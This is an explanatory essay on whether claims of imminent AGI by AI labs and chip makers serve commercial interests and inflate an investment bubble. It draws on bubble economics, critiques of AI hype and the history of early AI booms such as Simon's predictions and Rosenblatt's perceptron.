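# Do claims of imminent AGI serve commercial interests and inflate an AI bubble?

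## What is claimed about AGI, hype and a bubble?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of the companies that build AI, or that sell the chips for it, have said publicly that AGI is near or already here. Critics reply that the companies say this because it brings in money, and that the resulting investment has become a bubble, a period in which asset prices or investment far exceed what later earnings can justify. The charges of hype and of a bubble often appear together. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, for example, McNamee (2026) dismisses talk of rogue machines and warns of a financial bubble.

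On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He also mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Daniel Sims linked the declaration to Nvidia's chip sales in the title of his TechSpot article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Sims added that Huang had already declared AGI in March, citing popular AI agents, and had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call in August.

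Such an article leaves the reader with a vague suspicion. Nobody disputes that Nvidia earns more when people buy more chips. But that doesn't establish whether AGI has arrived, whether Huang's post led anyone to spend more, or whether those 400,000 chips will earn back their price.

### The terms and the parties

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI is here comes from how the term is defined. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a higher bar than matching people at most intellectual work, since the system has to outperform them and work largely on its own. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives OpenAI's old definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, a test that a model could fail even if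 it met the charter's definition.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets a lower bar for AGI. He argues that it came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them for. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by Musser, contrasts this view with that of Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Huang's post was false by Bach's standard but true by that of Agüera y Arcas, which had been met several years earlier. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

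Test results are striking but do not settle the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66 per cent with the standard tools and 99.9 per cent with an enhanced set, according to Forlini. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8 per cent. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, nonetheless told Musser that Astra did only what Goertzel could do alone, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

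Hype means promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them and draw attention or money. Whether a promise is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made. Someone who promises a cure on the basis of three patients is hyping it, even if the cure later works.

To call something a bubble one needs an idea of what the asset is really worth. Economists call this its fundamental value: the income the asset can be expected to produce, discounted to today. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, the lecture Robert Shiller gave on receiving the Nobel prize in economics, writes the simplest version for a share as a sum, which comes out like this:

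P = E[ D₀/(1+r) + D₁/(1+r)² + D₂/(1+r)³ + … ]

P is the price, the D's are the dividends in successive years, r is the yearly discount rate, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. A share that will pay $10 a year for ever is worth $200 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and $100 at 10 per cent, so two sensible people who know the dividends exactly can still disagree by a factor of two about its value. AI companies' future earnings are much less certain. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying out $1,000 next year and will otherwise pay nothing. At a 5 per cent rate, its fundamental value is about $95. A price of $500 would be too high even if the company went on to pay the $1,000. A buyer who pays $95 will probably lose it all, but the price was still fair, so losses alone do not prove that there was a bubble.

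Investors (shareholders, venture funds and lenders) put money into frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs spend much of it on computing power, a lot of which they rent from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Hyperscalers buy chips, mainly from Nvidia. A belief that AGI is near helps all of these parties, but at different times. A lab can sell its shares for more. An investor who already holds a stake sees it rise in value; Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank invests heavily in AI, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" at the January 2025 press conference for Stargate, a data-centre venture. Nvidia is paid when it sells the chips, whether or not the buyer ever makes a profit with them.

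### Four links

The commercial-interest argument is the argument that people make or amplify claims of near AGI because the claims bring them money. Joined to the charge of a bubble, it has four links:

1. Gain: the people who say that AGI is near, or their companies, make money when others believe it.
2. Exaggeration: the claim goes beyond the evidence.
3. Influence: the claim raises investment in AI above what it would otherwise have been.
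4. Excess: the investment is more than AI can earn back.

Each of these can be true while another is false, as two invented cases show. Suppose the founder of a lab tells investors that AGI is two years away and raises $5 billion. The investors had already set that money aside for AI and would otherwise have given it to a rival lab. The founder has gained, but total investment is unchanged. Or suppose a retired professor who owns no shares publishes a careful forecast of early AGI, and pension funds read it and buy chip stocks. The forecast has influenced investment, though the professor neither exaggerated nor gained from it.

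A sincere and correct forecast can also feed a bubble. Suppose a lab sincerely predicts AGI by 2029, on good evidence, and is right. Four other labs get there within a few months. Each of the five has spent $200 billion, but their systems do much the same work, so customers can bargain the price down to barely above the cost of the electricity. The customers benefit greatly, while the investors recover a fraction of their trillion dollars. The arrival of AGI therefore wouldn't rule out a bubble, because investors' returns also depend on who keeps the earnings.

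Claims about AGI can involve gain, exaggeration and influence without leading to excess. Suppose a chip maker's chief executive announces AGI in order to sell chips, when the evidence supports only a very good programming assistant. Customers believe the announcement and buy more chips than they had planned, but the programming assistants then earn twice what the chips cost. Excess can also arise when AGI claims have no influence. Hyperscalers might overbuild because each fears losing ordinary cloud customers to the others, even if nobody on their boards considers AGI.

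A critic must prove different things depending on the charge. To show that talk of AGI inflates a bubble, the critic needs to establish influence and excess. Exaggeration is not strictly necessary, and gain only supplies a motive. A critic who asserts all four links has much more to prove. If the critic gave each link an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

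### Motive and truth

Concluding that Huang's claim is false because he profits if people believe it is a mistake that logicians call the circumstantial ad hominem. A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but the roof may well leak. In the same way, a chief executive with a fortune in shares might predict AGI within three years whatever the evidence, and still be right.

A speaker's motive changes how much a listener can learn from a claim that AGI is near. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI is near. An independent researcher then says that it is, and would say so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the listener should move to about 63 per cent. If the speaker were instead an executive who would say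 it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were not, the listener should move only to about 31 per cent. The executive's claim is very weak evidence that AGI is near, but it is not evidence that AGI is far off.

By the same arithmetic, an interested speaker's silence is some evidence too. If the executive had the chance to announce that AGI was near and did not, the listener's estimate that it is near should drop to about 18 per cent, because this executive nearly always makes the announcement. If a company talked up AGI mainly when its research was going badly, its claims would even be a reason to doubt that AGI was near. But a critic would have to show that pattern, because the profit motive alone does not establish it.

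A speaker's commercial interest is a stronger reason for doubt the more listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI is testimony, and Brockman's position at OpenAI is a good reason to give it little weight. A benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce calls for much less doubt, whoever published it first. Vague claims deserve more suspicion than precise ones, because a speaker who never defines AGI is hard to prove wrong. The same applies to critics, who have books and subscriptions to sell. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) told a newsletter's paying readers that predictions of disaster impress investors, and the subscription fee is no reason to think Marx wrong.

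### Lying, exaggeration, motivated belief and error

A claim that goes beyond the evidence may be a lie, an exaggeration, a motivated belief or an honest error, depending on what the speaker believes and why. For example, a chief executive might tell investors that AGI will arrive within two years. If she privately expects it to take ten, she is lying. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of it arriving that soon but says "will" anyway, she is exaggerating. If she sincerely expects it in two years, but only because her financial stake led her to read hopeful results more carefully than discouraging ones, her belief is motivated. If she has weighed the evidence fairly and is mistaken, she has made an honest error.

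An investor who acts on her words loses the same amount in all of these cases. The differences matter for deciding blame and for what evidence could reveal the truth. If she is lying, a leaked message in which she tells a colleague "ten years" would expose it. If her belief is motivated, there would be no such message to leak, because she says the same thing in private as in public.

Because the term AGI is loose, a speaker can also say that AGI has arrived, mean it in Agüera y Arcas's modest sense, and let investors picture a machine that replaces most of a company's staff. This comes closest to exaggeration, though the speaker could defend every word.

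Commercial interest can also shape what the public hears without distorting anybody's judgement. If ten founders honestly disagree about when AGI will come, and investors fund the three most optimistic, the heads of the funded labs will be more optimistic than founders as a whole. So even if lab leaders mean what they say, money could still have influenced which opinions the public hears.

### Can anyone recognise a bubble before it bursts?

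Excess is the hardest link to check during a boom, and economists disagree about whether it can be checked at all. Eugene Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize while holding nearly opposite views on this. According to a summary by WNIN (2013), a public radio station, Fama holds that prices at any moment reflect the collective wisdom of everyone in the market, and that investors would stop buying if prices were clearly too high. Shiller, in a column for The Moscow Times, recalled a 2010 interview in which Fama said, "I don't even know what a bubble means." Fama also suspects that journalists celebrate whoever predicted the last crash and never count that person's failed predictions. Fama said ten correct calls in a row would be convincing, and Shiller replied that he could probably do it if he lived long enough.

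Shiller thinks of a bubble as a social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person, and people amplify whatever stories might justify the rise. His main evidence is the volatility of share prices. If prices were simply good forecasts of future dividends, they should not vary much more than those dividends warrant, but his tests on American data suggested that dividends could not explain most of the stock market's movement. Fama's side can point out that daily price changes are almost impossible to predict. Shiller answers that this proves little, because a fad that builds up and fades over years would barely show in daily prices. The difficulty with the $10 share underlies this dispute. Nobody can observe the income that investors ought to expect or the rate at which they ought to discount it, so a price that looks absurd on one set of assumptions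 can look fair on another.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested this disagreement in *Bubbles for Fama*, using American industry returns from 1926 to 2014 and international sector returns from 1985 to 2014. They found, as Fama had argued, that a steep rise in an industry's share prices does not, on average, predict unusually low returns afterwards. But a steep rise did predict a much higher chance of a crash, and features such as volatility, trading volume and the issue of new shares helped to forecast which booms would end in one. Soaring AI share prices are therefore a fair reason to worry about a crash, but not a good reason to expect that the average buyer will do badly. American health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65 per cent a year for another three years.

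## Why do critics say that AI companies profit from predicting AGI?

Critics of the AI companies argue that they can make money from the prospect of AGI long before anybody builds it. The journalist Brian Merchant makes this case in the most detail in *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report on OpenAI for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. He starts from an interview in spring 2019, when OpenAI had never had any revenue. Sam Altman, who ran the company, said on stage that he had no idea how it would make money. OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system to find them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he really believed it. In Merchant's view, the promise of AGI served as OpenAI's business model until the company had products to sell.

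Merchant also thinks OpenAI talks about AGI most when it needs money. The company made AGI its official goal in April 2018, two months after announcing that it was looking for more funders and that Elon Musk, its largest early donor, was leaving. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, again citing AGI, and in July it put the term in the headline of its announcement that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. In July 2024, weeks after Goldman Sachs and the venture firm Sequoia published doubts about the returns on AI, OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI, which it planned to share with investors.

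These dates are suggestive but weak evidence. OpenAI was looking for money during most of those years, so almost anything it announced came close in time to a deal. Merchant's own chronology also includes an exception, the $10 billion partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in January 2023. It was ten times the size of their first, and OpenAI's statement did not mention AGI. The causation may run the other way. According to Altman, OpenAI's leaders worked out in early 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. A company that needs that much money to build AGI will naturally talk about AGI when it raises funds. Merchant would have a much stronger case if a count of all OpenAI's announcements showed that mentions of AGI rose before each funding round and fell afterwards.

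Merchant accepts in the report that Altman was answering earnestly and that many people at OpenAI believe in the risks they describe, but considers their sincerity irrelevant because the talk works as marketing either way. This is a fair argument that OpenAI benefits from such talk, but it doesn't settle whether Altman and his colleagues exaggerated.

### Selling something that nobody has defined

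Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, say that AGI is loosely defined and that the definitions mostly suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, once agreed on a definition based on $100 billion of profit. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* (2025), an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe claims of machine consciousness as a tactic for selling AI. They say that most people in the industry just want systems that look intelligent, so as to get ahead in a crowded market.

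The critics' examples vary in strength. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it and fired Lemoine for leaking company information. Merchant adds that Google held back a rival to ChatGPT partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. Google apparently did not think that talk of sentience would help it sell AI.

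A better example from Bender and Hanna is a 2023 paper in which researchers at Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI's success, claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. Bender and Hanna found that the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. When they complained, the Microsoft team deleted the definition and the citation. A company that claims to see signs of AGI without a sound definition of it deserves the criticism. But Bender and Hanna also argue that nobody can measure general intelligence at all. Even if they are right, one can still check, job by job, whether a machine does the work that people do.

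In the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory. Heaven says a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they pushed back their predicted dates for AGI rather than deciding it was out of reach.

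But a reasonable forecaster also moves the date back after a disappointing result. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and then sees slow progress should perhaps say 2029. The comparison with conspiracy theories would be closer if forecasters never changed the date in response to results, or if they moved it earlier after good results but never later after bad ones. Heaven admits that the analogy is imperfect and does not mean to dismiss the field's results. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal quoted in the essay, thinks the comparison is backwards and that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI will not come.

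### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain how a promise can keep attracting money for years without being fulfilled. The paper's new term, "deep hype", refers to hype about a transformation of civilisation at an undefined point in the future, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. Ordinary hype is short-lived and concerns a particular product or breakthrough.

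By contrast, when a company promises to sell a car battery with a range of 1,000 kilometres by 2028, everyone knows what to measure and when. If the car stops after 600 kilometres, investors can say that the company has failed.

Nobody has agreed on what to measure for AGI, so a believer can call an impressive model a step towards it and say that a disappointing one was never meant to be AGI. The vagueness also attracts a wider range of investors. One may hope for new drugs and another for cheaper call centres, and both can fund the same company without discovering that they expect different things.

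The date is often vague as well. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and five thousand is almost fourteen. That is soon enough to make investors hurry, but the forecast sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

If AGI would end disease and scarcity, even a small chance of it can seem worth a great deal. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $10 trillion from AGI. Before any discount for time, that chance is worth $100 billion. If a sceptic persuades the investor that the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the value falls to $10 billion. But a promoter can restore it by saying that the prize is $100 trillion, and nobody has evidence to refute either number. Warnings that AGI could cause human extinction raise the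 stakes in a similar way.

Promoters can easily renew a promise like this by setting a new date or moving on to a new name. At the Stargate press conference, Masayoshi Son predicted that AGI was coming very soon, then added that AGI was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would come after it.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine such uncertainties. Four concern the technology: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical and bases it on selected statements by prominent people in AI. These can show that people make such promises, but not how common the promises are or that they moved any money. For instance, Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding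 cycles, but does not compare the two sets of dates. The chronology elsewhere is also unreliable, since the paper puts the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing held that May.

Some of the predictions in the paper are also more definite than the theory suggests. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. A single outcome cannot refute forecasts hedged this way, but people can compare a series of them with what happened.

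The events of September 2026 fit the idea of deep hype less well. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) still calls AGI a marketing term, but reports that Huang and Altman greeted GPT-6 Astra as the start of the age of AGI. Sellers who say that AGI is already here can no longer defer the test to a distant date, because customers can try the model immediately. The definition is still vague, though, so customers can find out what Astra does and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Deep hype therefore describes the promises of 2024 and 2025 better than the announcements of 2026, unless superintelligence now replaces AGI as the technology that is always promised for later.

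### How promises move people and money

Deep hype draws on the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field's subject as the informal production and circulation of expectations. Its central works include Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), an editorial by Borup and colleagues, including Brown and Harro van Lente. Brown and Michael say that promises give a new technology momentum, especially before it has proved useful, when it still needs funding.

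In a hypothetical case, a lab announces that in three years it will train a model with ten times its present computing power. An electricity company starts building a power station, a chip maker orders new machinery, and a few thousand students choose machine learning over chemistry, each partly because the others seem likely to act too. Three years later the lab finds the power, chips and engineers it needs, which it would not have found if everyone had waited for proof. The announcement helped bring about what it described, even though the evidence may have been weak when the lab made it.

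Expectations can have these effects without coming true. *Imagined Futures* (Beckert, 2016) calls shared images of an unknowable future "fictional expectations". These images free people from paralysing doubt so they can commit money and coordinate their plans, even if the images turn out to be wrong. Beckert distinguishes this from the theory that predictions tend to fulfil themselves. Investors might build all the power stations and still never get AGI. Beckert holds that economies can fall into crisis when an imagined future does not arrive.

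For the commercial-interest argument, this means that an exaggerated claim can still help to produce some of the progress it promises, and critics who treat all talk of AGI as empty miss one of its main effects. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published results suggesting that bigger models perform better, and Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that ChatGPT's success reinforced the point. If talk of AGI helped to pay for the bigger models, then it also helped to make a promise that went well beyond the evidence in 2018 less of an exaggeration later.

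Investors and journalists often describe the rise and fall of expectations with the hype cycle, a chart from the consulting firm Gartner. It shows interest in a technology rising sharply after a breakthrough to a peak of inflated expectations, dropping into a trough of disillusionment, and then climbing slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Some scholars, cited by Belsunces Gonçalves, call this a folk theory, meaning a rule of thumb that people in a trade share because it seems to match their experience, though no one has tested it systematically. Other critics in the same literature find the chart inaccurate and too simple, and worry that it misleads people who use it to make decisions. For example, the chart always shows a recovery, even though many technologies never recover, so it could reassure someone holding AI shares through a crash whether or not there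 was any reason for reassurance.

### Recruits, customers and politicians

Critics name several gains besides capital, and recruits are the easiest to document. Merchant quotes an email from November 2015 in which Musk asked for two versions of the post announcing OpenAI. One would appeal to the general public, because he saw value in "having the public root for us to succeed", and the other would be longer and more technical, for recruiting. Heaven reports a more damaging remark that an unnamed senior executive at an AI company made to MIT Technology Review. The executive said that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because the company can't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays very well, if it is any further off, and there is little point if it is any closer.

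Part of the reply is that research companies normally say what they are trying to make. A company that wants to build a fusion reactor tells the physicists it hires. OpenAI wrote about human-level AI when it launched in December 2015, almost seven years before ChatGPT, so it did not invent the aim to sell chatbots. Legg, who suggested the term AGI for the title of a 2007 book, told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put people on "the lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences even in 2010. Companies may well have amplified the idea once it became profitable, but some of its promoters believed in it when it lost them respect. This reply does not address the executive's remark, which concerns the choice of a date. If companies pick dates for their effect on applicants, they are at least exaggerating, but a single anonymous remark, perhaps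 a joke, does not show that they do.

Critics say that predictions of AGI also help sell AI to customers. Merchant argues that AGI is a version of the old dream of the fully automated factory, and that it appeals to managers for the same reason, that it would cut labour costs. The top level of OpenAI's 2024 scale was an AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Merchant suggests that, to managers disappointed by their chatbots, the scale meant that something better was coming and that they should keep their contracts. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that hype makes people buy because they fear missing a brief opportunity.

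Every industry promotes itself, and buyers learn to discount what they hear. The sociologist Kelly Joyce, whom Heaven interviewed, sees the predictions about AGI as part of a long habit of overpromising in the technology industry. Joyce means this as a criticism, since the public "get sucked in every time", but it also suggests that the predictions about AGI are nothing special. Customers are better protected than investors, because a firm can try today's model for a month and stop paying if it is no good, while an investor cannot try out AGI before investing in it. A customer takes a greater risk if it rebuilds its whole business around one supplier because it expects AGI next year.

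As for political favour, Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The AI Now Institute (2025) complains more broadly in *The AGI Mythology* that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate to push American firms ahead in a race to AGI. But a government worried about China would have reasons to support its AI companies even if it expected only better software and weapons. The critics show that politicians and companies talk about AGI in the same terms, but not how much less support politicians would have given without the prospect of AGI.

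### Costs and distraction

The AI Now Institute's most interesting argument is that the promise of AGI ends other arguments. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate. He argued that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change, so it is a better bet to build the data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute notes that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, while AGI's proponents seem to need only to say that it will. Engineers then become the experts on everything, and nurses or parents lose their say over how hospitals and schools use AI.

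Schmidt's reasoning is reasonable in form. If AGI were likely to arrive soon and make clean energy much cheaper, some extra emissions now could be worth it. But judging whether they are requires at least a rough probability, a date and some account of what AGI would do that engineers and governments can't. Without these, the same reasoning would justify any amount of emissions. This criticism holds regardless of when AGI arrives.

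Some critics argue that talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignores data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get very rich. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven that lobbying about ways AI might kill everyone has diverted attention from inequality. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that once people accept that AGI is bound to come, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the future to a small group of technologists.

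The distraction argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. That is plausible for a Senate hearing, where time spent on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software. It is less obvious for public attention over a year, because a reader frightened by one story about AI may become more attentive to the next. People can also hold both worries. Krueger expects AGI in about five years and thinks that superhuman AI will kill everybody, yet also complains that the industry's pursuit of AGI leads it to neglect real problems such as health care. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published on the same day as Lennard's article, calls for fear and aggressive regulation. Companies that hoped to escape regulation by talking about catastrophe would not welcome that call. Some rules, such as letting outside inspectors test models before release,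 would address both kinds of danger.

### Do the critics assume that AGI is far off?

Several of these writers assume that AGI is far off. Belsunces Gonçalves first calls its feasibility controversial and later says, without arguing for it, that AGI is not technically feasible. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that there is no real evidence that AGI is around the corner. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, warned investors in March 2025 that AI scaling had plateaued, meaning that more computing power no longer made models much better. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored many times higher on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 than any earlier OpenAI model. Progress had therefore not plateaued, although one can dispute whether the model is AGI and whether the gain came from computing power or better methods.

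The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was a good reason to doubt companies that said scale alone would be enough. It was a weaker reason to think AGI was distant, because the researchers were judging only one route to it and someone might find another. The survey also predates the models of 2026, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

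Much of the critics' case does not depend on AGI being far away. Merchant's account of how OpenAI raised money and sold software would still be true if AGI arrived tomorrow. Mocle also wrote that generative AI was becoming a commodity, with rival products that do much the same thing, and that its costs grew with every new user. A better model would not solve these problems by itself.

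## Did earlier AI booms run on similar promises?

The two early AI booms described in popular histories ran on promises much like today's, though bold promises did not always attract funding. AI researchers were predicting human-level machines decades before anyone could buy shares in an AI company. According to these histories, each boom ended in an AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell after unmet promises. They usually date the first winter from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987, but the first may have been little more than a few bad years for some famous laboratories.

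### Ten years to a thinking machine

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", though he warned that examples were still very few. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Their best evidence was a program they had written with Clifford Shaw, which could find proofs of mathematical theorems.

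He then made four predictions for the next ten years, listed in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

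IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon's chess prediction could be checked in 1967, unlike the deep hype that Belsunces Gonçalves describes. But Simon also said that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, which is close to a prediction of AGI and had no date. In 1960 he gave a date, writing that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

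It is hard to trace any money to the speech. The audience was fellow researchers, and Simon and Newell already had backing when they began their work at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit that supported the US Air Force. But Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, that the young field had so little to sell that it depended on convincing rich sponsors that a spectacular success was just ahead. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a contemporary reader mocked this habit by offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions.

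Simon seems to have believed his predictions. In a 1998 email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was 82 and had no obvious grant to win by defending them. But a proud man might also defend a forecast that had missed its deadline by decades, so the email is only moderate evidence of what he believed in 1957.

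### The Navy's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that learned without a programmer's rules. His perceptron was a three-layer network. Sensory units responded to light and sent signals through fixed, random connections to a middle layer. Each active unit in the middle layer added its own weight to a total, and the machine gave one of two answers depending on whether the total passed a threshold. When the answer was wrong, the trainer adjusted the weights of the active units towards the right answer.

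In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. They simulated one on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer and showed it squares on the left or right of a field, and it got the side right in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to Visionary Marketing (2024), which retells the newspaper's story, the Navy hoped to have the first real machine in about a year for $100,000.

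The demonstration did not come close to supporting that. The simulated perceptron classified pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size if both appeared in random positions.

Rosenblatt later blamed the journalists. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962), he compared them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns. But he had given them plenty of material. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim at the time that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

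The Navy had supported Rosenblatt since July 1957, a year before the headlines, so the publicity did not win him his first grant, but it may have helped him keep his funding. Marshall Yovits, who managed the project for the Navy, later said that a government body needs press releases to keep public support, and that Rosenblatt's laboratory had also welcomed the attention.

Rosenblatt became famous but did not get the much larger sums he wanted. The Navy's research office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. People remember Rosenblatt for hype, but Marvin Denicoff, another Navy research manager, thought he never attracted that kind of money because he offered traditional science and no large practical benefit.

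Rosenblatt's rivals also had money at stake. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT favoured programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, and ARPA paid for much of that work. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machines could not do. Papert later acknowledged that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort go to what they considered misleading uses of neural networks.

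Minsky and Papert's criticism was correct for simple perceptrons. Suppose one has to detect whether exactly one of two lamps is lit. Give the lamps weights a and b, and have the perceptron output "yes" when the weights of the lit lamps add up to more than a threshold t. It must output "no" when both lamps are off, so t cannot be below zero. It must output "yes" when either lamp is on alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both lamps are on. Training cannot fix this. A network with more layers can solve the problem, but researchers then had no efficient way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be unproductive.

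That guess was wrong. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, and similar networks recognise faces and translate speech, as Rosenblatt promised in 1958. His promise was still hype by the definition used here, because his program at the time could only tell left from right. But a reader who dismissed neural networks because of Rosenblatt's exaggeration or Minsky and Papert's theorems would have missed the most successful line of research in the field.

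### The committees and the cuts

Machine translation was the first large AI project to lose its funding. American military and intelligence agencies had funded it generously, and in 1964 the government appointed seven scientists under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories to assess its progress. In its 1966 report, the committee, known as ALPAC, was very sceptical of the work so far and recommended more basic research. American funding for machine translation then largely stopped.

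In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI. His report, published the next year, concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He supported work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but saw no case for a general science of machine intelligence that would join them. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities.

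The historian Jon Agar, whose work Haigh draws on, thinks AI researchers had made themselves easy to attack by blurring the line between a narrow program and general intelligence, so that small results implied vast promises. When Lighthill challenged that connection, the small results looked like failures too. But Haigh says the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain.

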